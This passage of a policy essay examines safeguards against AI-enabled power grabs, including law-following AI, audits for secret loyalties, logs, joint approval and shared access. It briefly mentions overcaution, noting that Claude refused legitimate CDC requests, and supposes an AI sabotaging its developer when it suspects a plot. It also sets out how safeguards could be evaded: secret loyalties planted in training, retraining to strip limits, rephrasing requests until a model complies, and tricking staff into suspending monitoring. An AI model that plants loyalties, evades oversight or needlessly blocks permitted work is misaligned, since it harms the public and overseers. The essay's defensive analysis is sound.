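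Forethought proposes three rules to prevent that outcome. Outsiders would oversee how the leading company trains and uses its AI. The company would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It would also have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. At recent rates of progress, the third rule could still leave the leader about eight months ahead. In the earlier example, the rule would have limited company A's advantage over company B to about tenfold, instead of the 81-fold advantage A gained within a year.

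These rules have drawbacks. Selling weights spreads dangerous abilities to more companies and increases the number of places the weights could be stolen from. A smaller lead also makes it harder for the leader to pause, so anyone who thinks alignment is difficult and needs a long pause has a reason to prefer one project.

Competition can also weaken a company's resistance to government, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon showed. If there were only one project and its engineers refused a government demand, the government would have no other supplier. This favours merging the projects, but only until AI can do the engineers' work or the project's head finds more compliant engineers.

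Forethought also disputes the claim that competition will end in one project anyway. Rising costs favour fewer companies, but if AI revenue is more than double the cost of training, the market can support two. Governments usually oppose monopolies, and they can get the AI they need through contracts.

Forethought also describes a compromise in which one project does only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. The project would then share its models with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would end the race to train ever-larger models while keeping competition over products. But every company would start from the project's models, so a loyalty planted in pre-training might survive in all of their versions. To detect it, the companies would need the right to examine the training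 data, and would have to exercise that right.

### Several companies under one ruler

Rival companies protect a country from its own government only if they can defy it. China has several leading AI developers that compete with one another, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, but its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its Company Law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations. Rules that China issued in 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public AI services could sway public opinion. The rules exempted AI that was not offered to the public, so regulators learned little from them about internal models.

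Chinese law puts the armed forces under the party's leadership, and Xi Jinping heads both the party and the commission that commands the forces. In 2018 the National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. Companies have little chance of resisting the state. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them the month before.

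Competition between developers has therefore given China little protection against its ruler. Merging the developers would change less there than in the United States, where Anthropic took the government to court and won. A merger might still matter, because rival developers could expose an AI system's secret loyalty to a company chief, which the party would want to know about.

### The United States at the end of 2026

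The United States has no national project. Several companies compete under the voluntary accord of September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. Mascellino reports that the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law.

The nearest thing to a central authority is the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Jay Clayton chairs, which Trump announced on 4 October. It coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Emil Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump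 announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force does not build AI and has no statutory authority. But its leaders have considerable power in their other jobs, because the Pentagon buys AI, the intelligence agencies examine unreleased models, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies. An informal body like this can pressure companies without any limits set by Congress.

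At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other incidents, and the force warned them not to report late. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulator, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

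All this is closer to supervision than to a merger. A national security memorandum from June also points away from a single project, since it directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt models from several suppliers, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one company's hidden loyalty to spread through the whole military, but it would not help against a president whom all the suppliers obeyed.

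Several proposals would go further by giving the public a share of the companies. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Altman has reportedly floated giving the public 5% of each leading company (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest developers' stock and put the shares in a fund worth roughly $7 trillion, which would pay every American more than $1,000 a year (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI*, 2026).

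The bill would cover AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue, and it had no cosponsors when Columbia Gorge News reported on it in June. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* concedes that the bill would not nationalise AI outright, but says it would give the government considerable control.

The fund's control over a company depends on the size of its stake and on who votes its shares. A 5% stake could not remove a chief executive by itself. With 50%, nobody could outvote the fund, and in most companies it would need only a few other shareholders to replace the board. Independent trustees with that power could be a good check on a chief executive. But a president who could dismiss the trustees could choose the heads of all the leading AI companies while the companies still looked like rivals.

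Others want outright public ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control if investors abandon them. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman's (2026) follow-up to the October column, calls for expropriating the companies without waiting for investors to leave and without rescuing their owners. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, opposes nationalisation but said in June that "the momentum" was with those who want it (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes Sanders's bill but admitted that it appeals even to conservatives (Ma, 2026).

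These proposals are mostly about who should profit from AI and whether billionaires should control it. Public ownership would address both concerns, but it would put the companies' AI under the executive branch unless Congress wrote the law to prevent that. Ackerman complains in the follow-up that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but under public ownership the security agencies could end up running them.

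## Safeguards a plan could include

A plan can limit what the leaders of the top AI projects are able to do with the AI, no matter who owns the projects. Forethought recommends rules about how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and steps that spread AI and oversight among more people. The table lists the main measures in that order.

| Measure | What it requires | Who carries it out | What it blocks |
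|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | AI refuses to break the law or help anyone else break it | Developers, and governments through laws and contracts | Singular loyalty |
| Divided command of military AI | Nobody can direct enough weapons alone to stage a coup | Armed forces and legislatures | Singular loyalty |
| No partisan use of government AI | Agencies use AI only for their official work | Agencies, under outside oversight | Backsliding |
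| No help with secret loyalties | AI refuses to plant one or to get around a project's security | Developers | Secret loyalty |
| Alignment audits | Auditors see the model, its training data and the code | Independent auditors, if developers let them in | Secret loyalty |
| Logs of internal use | Reviewers check what everyone asks of the AI, including leaders | Developers and outside reviewers | Secret loyalty, exclusive access |
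| Joint approval | Nobody can retrain a model or remove its limits alone | Developers | Secret loyalty, exclusive access |
| Shared access | Legislators, courts, auditors and the opposition get AI as strong as the leaders' | Developers, if the law requires it | Exclusive access |
| Several suppliers | The military and government buy from independent AI projects | Defence ministries and other agencies | Secret loyalty |
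| Protected warnings | Employees can report danger without losing their jobs | Legislatures and courts | Any plot that employees can see |

### AI that refuses illegal orders

An AI that follows the law would refuse an order to arrest legislators, as a good soldier would. Forethought wants developers to train all advanced AI, and above all autonomous weapons, to follow the law. Jordan Fisher goes further in *Liberty by Design* (2025), a short book about protecting democracy from automated government. Fisher would make it unconstitutional to build AI of human ability or above that doesn't respect the US Constitution and the courts' interpretation of it. If somebody built such AI anyway, the government could not lawfully use it.

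Planting a secret loyalty in an AI may be legal, so Forethought wants a separate rule that AI refuse to help with it. Such a rule could hinder researchers who plant loyalties to test their audits. Forethought suggests that the AI could help with such work but log it, so that reviewers can compare it with the person's official duties, or that it could help only after several people sign off.

Weapons also need rules about who commands them. An army could keep its normal hierarchy and give each junior officer a few machines, so that a general would still need those officers' cooperation. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several officials had approved and that a court could veto. If three officials must approve, and each independently has a 20% chance of going along with a coup, the chance that all three do is 0.8%. But a president who appoints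 the officials can keep replacing those who refuse. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. The attorney general refused and resigned, the deputy refused too, and the next official in line carried out the order.

Nixon left office less than ten months after two Justice Department officials refused to fire the Watergate special prosecutor, partly because their refusals had shown the public how serious the matter was. An AI's refusal inside a classified system would not alert the public. Forethought suggests configuring AI to alert independent people when someone asks it for help with a coup. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude, for now, to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet. That caution is reasonable, since a false accusation of treason could do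 great harm. A simpler arrangement would automatically send every military order that an AI refuses to a legislative committee and let people decide which refusals matter.

Forethought also suggests a rule under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens. At home they could act only against foreign invaders or other AI systems, and human soldiers would deal with any uprising. This rule needs less legal judgment, because a weapon can check whether it is on home soil much more easily than whether a decree is constitutional. But a leader might falsely describe protesters as foreign agents, and unarmed robots could still blockade a parliament.

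### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to refuse to help with a power grab, as a conscientious soldier or employee might. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls this encouragement of conscientious objection the document's most striking feature. The constitution asks Claude to judge whether someone's power is legitimate by considering whether they gained it through a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still check them, and whether they act openly. Claude should also weigh how much power is at stake and how hard the result would be to reverse. If Claude becomes persuaded to help someone gain outsized power, it should suspect manipulation.

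These questions don't depend on what is legal, so they could apply to a sudden coup and also to backsliding, such as when a leader removes a check on their power by lawfully packing a court.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on specific prohibitions. The company promises not to let its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic life. The highest-level rules, which customers can't override, include a ban on breaking the law. When two of these rules conflict, a model should default to inaction. An AI following these rules should refuse to help with a military coup because coups are illegal, but it would have less reason to object to a power grab carried out through a series of lawful steps.

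OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the red lines did not change and the order of authority stayed basically the same. The new version forbids models to get around a prohibition by delegating the task. This would close a loophole in which a chief executive's AI refuses to plant a secret loyalty but asks another AI to do it.

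OpenAI has a principled reason for leaving less to the model's judgment than Anthropic does. As *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's approach, because Anthropic shapes the judgment that Claude would use. In the same document, OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise a model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Such a promise would have ruled out the secret instructions to the public model in *AI 2027*.

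Neither company's document reports how often its models refuse to help with a power grab. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude may fall short of the document's ideals. The closest published figure is in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. This suggests that few consumers ask for such help, but it doesn't measure how often Claude gives it or how a special model would answer a president's staff.

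A convincing test would also have to be very large. If a model refused 1,000 varied requests for help with a coup, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a leader who kept rephrasing the request would have about a 95% chance of getting help within 1,000 attempts, if each attempt were independent. Refusals therefore work much better when somebody notices repeated attempts.

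The companies can also rewrite these documents whenever they like. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it would be too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, because Anthropic is still drafting answers to very hard questions. That seems right for most of the text, but changes to the passages on seizing power could require the consent of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A critic writing for Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to write a constitution at all. Anthropic has a separate usage policy for customers and tightened its rules on surveillance, election targeting and weapons software from 12 November (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*), but that policy doesn't restrain Anthropic itself.

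### When the law itself is in dispute

An AI that follows the law still needs a way to interpret it, and Forethought finds a danger in each of three approaches. The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, but the writer may have had intentions that no other reader could detect. It could obey its prediction of how a court or committee would rule, but then the committee could stage a coup by ruling that it was in charge. Or it could interpret the text itself, but someone might find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought also considers having the AI predict what a committee would decide in good faith, though this is hard to define.

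Fisher's proposal to follow the courts is probably the best default in a country with independent judges, but it can fail when the top court helps a leader hold on to power illegitimately. In December 2010 Côte d'Ivoire's electoral commission announced that Alassane Ouattara had won the presidential election. The Constitutional Council, led by an ally of the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, threw out votes from areas that supported Ouattara and declared Gbagbo the winner. Military AI that obeyed the highest constitutional authority would have fought for Gbagbo in the conflict that followed, in which about 3,000 people died.

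One way to reduce the problem is to have AI protect the process for settling the dispute rather than settle the dispute itself. The AI would carry on with routine duties but refuse orders that stop a court, legislature or electorate from deciding. Under South Korea's constitution, for example, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. If robots had been sent to the Assembly in December 2024, they could have recognised that blocking the doors might prevent this vote without knowing whether Yoon's decree was valid.

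This default would have been less useful in Côte d'Ivoire, where two official bodies had already issued contradictory decisions. Forethought's most confident recommendation is to search for such cases in advance, including absurd and controversial ones, and to test both the rules and the models against them. Countries could also use the results to fix their laws. For example, if several AI systems disagree about who commands the army after a disputed election, the legislature should probably clarify the succession rules before it buys robot soldiers.

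### Refusing leaders and accepting correction

An AI that can refuse its leaders might also refuse to let anyone correct it. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to prevent this. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, explains in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that the constitution's highest priority is for Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's decisions to shut it down or retrain it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, in its latest text, similarly tells models to support correction and shutdown, and to flag signs that oversight has been compromised.

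Nobody can yet check reliably whether an AI has good values, and an AI with bad values would also resist correction. False alarms are also likely to outnumber real power grabs. If one request in a million is part of a power grab, and the AI wrongly suspects one in every 10,000 ordinary requests, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real plot. These mistakes would be a nuisance if the AI only declined the requests, but disastrous if it sabotaged its developer.

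But a company chief can exploit an AI that always accepts correction. If the AI refuses to help, the chief can have it retrained until it agrees. Fisher tells a story in which military AI keeps refusing orders it considers unethical. A general complains to the president, who puts pressure on the AI companies. The few people able to retrain the model remove its ethical limits, and nobody else notices.

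Anthropic's constitution contains a partial safeguard. Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is retraining it without authorisation, or that Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not lie, sabotage anything, escape or resist retraining, so the people in charge could still replace it.

An AI can be both correctable and hard to use for a coup only if no one can correct it alone. Several people with different loyalties would have to approve any change to whom the AI obeys or what it refuses.

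### Auditors, logs and shared keys

In experiments, auditors did best when they could read the training data. Forethought also wants them to have the training code, its full history of changes and records of the AI's own work on it. If a company won't give outsiders all this, its internal team could run the deep audit while outsiders run a shallower one. That is a poor substitute when the chief executive is the suspect, because the internal team works for the chief executive.

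Other measures try to prevent tampering. Different teams could write the model specification, turn it into training data and run the training, even after AI can do all of these jobs. A plotter would then need allies in several teams. Developers could also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. The fingerprint would expose later tampering but not a loyalty planted during training.

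Helpful-only models need the tightest control because they don't refuse any requests. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use one, or training such models only for particular tests and deleting them afterwards.

Logs let reviewers check what leaders do with the AI. If reviewers read a random 1% of a plotter's requests, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100 suspicious requests, but only about a 5% chance if there are five. AI reviewers could read everything, but people would need to be confident that those reviewers aren't loyal to the plotter. Planting a sophisticated loyalty in an AI probably takes many requests, so logs should help to catch it. Logs are much less useful against a single order to armed robots, because reviewers may not read it until the coup is over.

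Forethought's final layer is a drill in which a designated team tries to plant a loyalty in a model or obtain a helpful-only model under realistic conditions. Kastner's story suggests one test, in which the team could send security staff an urgent request, apparently from the chief executive, to suspend monitoring for a few hours. If the staff agree, the company's other protections are much weaker than they appear.

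### Employees who raise the alarm

Logs and approvals depend on people who are willing to object, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised doubts about whether people can do so. The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

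The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It's unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, partly because they make model weights harder to steal. Nobody has suggested that this dispute involved a power grab. But if a chief executive were planning one, employees would have to decide whether to warn outsiders without knowing whether the company would treat the warning as a breach of confidentiality. If the fear the researchers describe is widespread, it weakens several safeguards.

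The most relevant law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

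The law has two relevant gaps. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, so a researcher who went to one first might have to rely on other legal protections. It also defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage from weapons, certain crimes committed by AI without meaningful human oversight, or AI that escapes control. An AI secretly loyal to the chief executive might not meet that definition. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but planting a secret loyalty may not break any law. Legislators could close the second gap by making undisclosed loyalties illegal, which would also give law-following AI a clear reason to refuse to help plant them.

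Federal law could also remove the state's protections. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Proposals for such bans often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that SB 53 probably wouldn't qualify, because it singles out AI companies. When LawAI wrote about this in late 2025, federal protection for AI whistleblowers was only one of several measures Congress might consider.

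### AI for Congress, the courts and the opposition

Most safeguards inside a project assume that somebody outside could act on a warning. Fisher worries that an automated executive branch would leave a human Congress far behind, since the executive employs many more people and would gain the most from AI. Four proposals address this directly:

- Every member of Congress would have AI as strong as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole would have as much computing power as the executive.
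- Congress would have automated inspectors, vetted by both branches, in place of inspectors general whom the president can dismiss.
- Those inspectors would see every instruction to the executive's AI, every answer and the AI's written reasoning, minute by minute.
- If they found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly stop paying for the computers that run the executive's AI.

The last proposal is the hardest to make work. Congress controls spending, but cutting off money it has already granted normally takes a new law, which the president can veto. It would be better for the money to run out every few months unless Congress renewed it, so that Congress could stop the payments by doing nothing. The Constitution already limits army funding to two years at a time for a similar reason. But a budget dispute could then shut down systems the country needs for its defence. Presidents also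 find ways around a lack of money. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Trump administration paid soldiers with unspent research funds.

Access to the logs looks more promising because it wouldn't require Congress to agree on anything, provided that the minority party had access too. When the president's party controls both houses, its leaders may prefer not to look. Forethought therefore wants members of all major parties to receive information and AI capabilities, along with auditors, foreign allies and, where possible, journalists. Opposition parties would also need to use strong AI privately for their own planning, because a campaign would be easy to defeat if the government could see every question it asked.

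Courts would have to rule much faster than South Korea's did on martial law. Judges could use AI to sort through evidence and past rulings, and a few judges could stay on call to decide within hours whether an order to military AI was lawful. They would also need a direct way to block the order, since their ruling would have little effect if it never reached the AI.

Fisher also proposes ways to audit AI companies without exposing their secrets. An AI auditor would examine a company's training process continuously and, if it found nothing wrong, forget what it had seen. But if the auditor later turned out to be compromised, nobody could go back to the evidence. A sealed copy that only a court could open would preserve more of the evidence, but the copy would be worth stealing.

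Audits also need an auditor people can trust. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people build and check the first trusted AI while humans still do much of the work, and that AI helps to check its successors. Several independent companies would each maintain such a chain, and their AIs would audit one another. If there were three chains, each with an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three were compromised would be 1 in 1,000. The real chance would be higher, because the companies share suppliers and research methods and one government could pressure them all. The chain has to begin before AI takes over the building of AI, and Fisher warned in May 2025 that this deadline might be very soon.

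Fisher also wants citizens to have their own resources. Open-source AI, with public training data, should be good enough to help people scrutinise the government but too weak to help them build weapons. Each person would have a guaranteed share of computing power that they could not sell, which would help an opposition that had a good open model but few chips to run it on. These shares would be very expensive to provide, and a government that controlled the data centres could cut people off.

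### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent projects to limit the damage from any one secret loyalty. It warns that this gives little protection if all the weapons manufacturers use the same project's AI to design their products.

In Davidson's illustration of a conventional coup, a tenth of the army was enough because the rest did nothing. By that standard, buying military robots equally from ten companies would not be safe if one company had built a secret loyalty into its robots and the other nine companies' robots stayed out of domestic disputes. The rule against firing on citizens would still let weapons act against other AI systems at home, so loyal robots could stop disloyal ones without having to decide which humans should govern. Forethought would also give weapons a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.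 No single official should hold all the switches, since a plotter could use them to disable the defenders.

### How each attacker could get around the safeguards

*Liberty by Design* advises planning on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. The table rates the measures against such a head of government, the head of a company, and a small faction, such as a few engineers or officers, acting without their leaders' knowledge. The ratings are judgments and assume that people set up each safeguard competently before the attack begins.

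| Safeguard | Head of government | Company chief | Small faction in a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Strong against open illegality, weak against backsliding or disputed law | Weak if the chief can order retraining | Strong |
| Rules in model specifications | Moderate, since another supplier may agree to drop them | Weak, since the chief can change them | Strong |
| Divided command of military AI | Moderate, since the leader can replace commanders | Strong, unless the chief's company compromised the weapons | Strong |
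| Ban on partisan use of government AI | Moderate if the opposition sees the logs, otherwise weak | Little effect | Little effect |
| Audits for secret loyalty | Weak if the executive chooses the auditors | Moderate with full access to training data | Moderate to strong |
| Logs of leaders' use | Strong only if outsiders see them | Strong if the board or government sees them | Strong |
| Joint approval for changes to a model | Moderate while the company can refuse | Moderate, since the chief may replace the approvers | Strong |
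| AI for the legislature, courts and opposition | Moderate to strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Several suppliers | Weak, since every supplier's AI may obey the same commander-in-chief | Strong | Strong |
| Whistleblower protection | Moderate, and weaker for classified work | Moderate, given the gaps in the law | Strong, since leaders want to know |

A faction is the easiest to stop because the leaders have a strong reason to enforce the rules against it. Stopping one could become harder once AI does most of the work and few staff remain. If the same three people run the logs, approve retraining and manage security, they can defeat every internal safeguard together, so these roles need to stay separate even when the staff is tiny.

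A company chief is harder to stop, and the main defence is to let someone outside the company see the logs and training records. Against a head of government, the best measures give strong AI and information to people the leader can't dismiss. No measure in the table works well against a president who moves slowly, keeps within the letter of the law and has majority support in Congress.

### Costs and enforcement

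Wider access also helps criminals and foreign spies. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes AI finding serious flaws in the internet's core software this autumn and expects other abilities with both good and bad uses to follow. Forethought would handle each kind of ability differently. Advice on politics and strategy could go to the public, while hacking tools would go first to the people protecting important systems. Weapons research would stay secret, with several parts of government overseeing it.

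The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access. If each of 500 people had a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. With 20 people, it would be about 2%. Twenty people drawn from both parties, the courts and the auditors might provide most of the protection against a coup with far less risk of a leak. Several parties can therefore keep watch on secret abilities without making them public.

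Joint approval makes sense for retraining a model or sending robots into a city, but it is slow, and a missile defence system may have only seconds to react. Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for bigger changes to a weapon's objectives, so individual shots would not need them. Companies also dislike keeping logs because courts can demand them as evidence. Overcautious AI can block legitimate work too, as when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Anthropic later enabled. The more legitimate work a safeguard blocks, the more easily a leader can justify removing it.

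These safeguards would be hard to enforce against a president, who can direct the Justice Department, pardon federal crimes, and, under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, claim broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Presidents have less control over state officials. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, answers to the state's voters and can seek penalties that a presidential pardon doesn't cover. Congress can impeach a president, but removal takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If AI already refuses unlawful orders, no one has to enforce that rule each day, and a leader has to act to change it. If changing it requires several people's signatures and leaves a record outside the executive branch, others have a chance to respond before the leader has AI that follows unlawful orders.

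Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. It still expects them to help, partly because many people would seize power only if it were easy, and partly because a leader who dismantled protections that others valued would meet resistance. It also hopes that even powerful people will support limits while they don't know who will be able to abuse the power. This gives legislators a practical reason to set a future start date. Nobody knows which party will hold the presidency after January 2029, so neither party can tell whether a law taking effect then would bind its own president.
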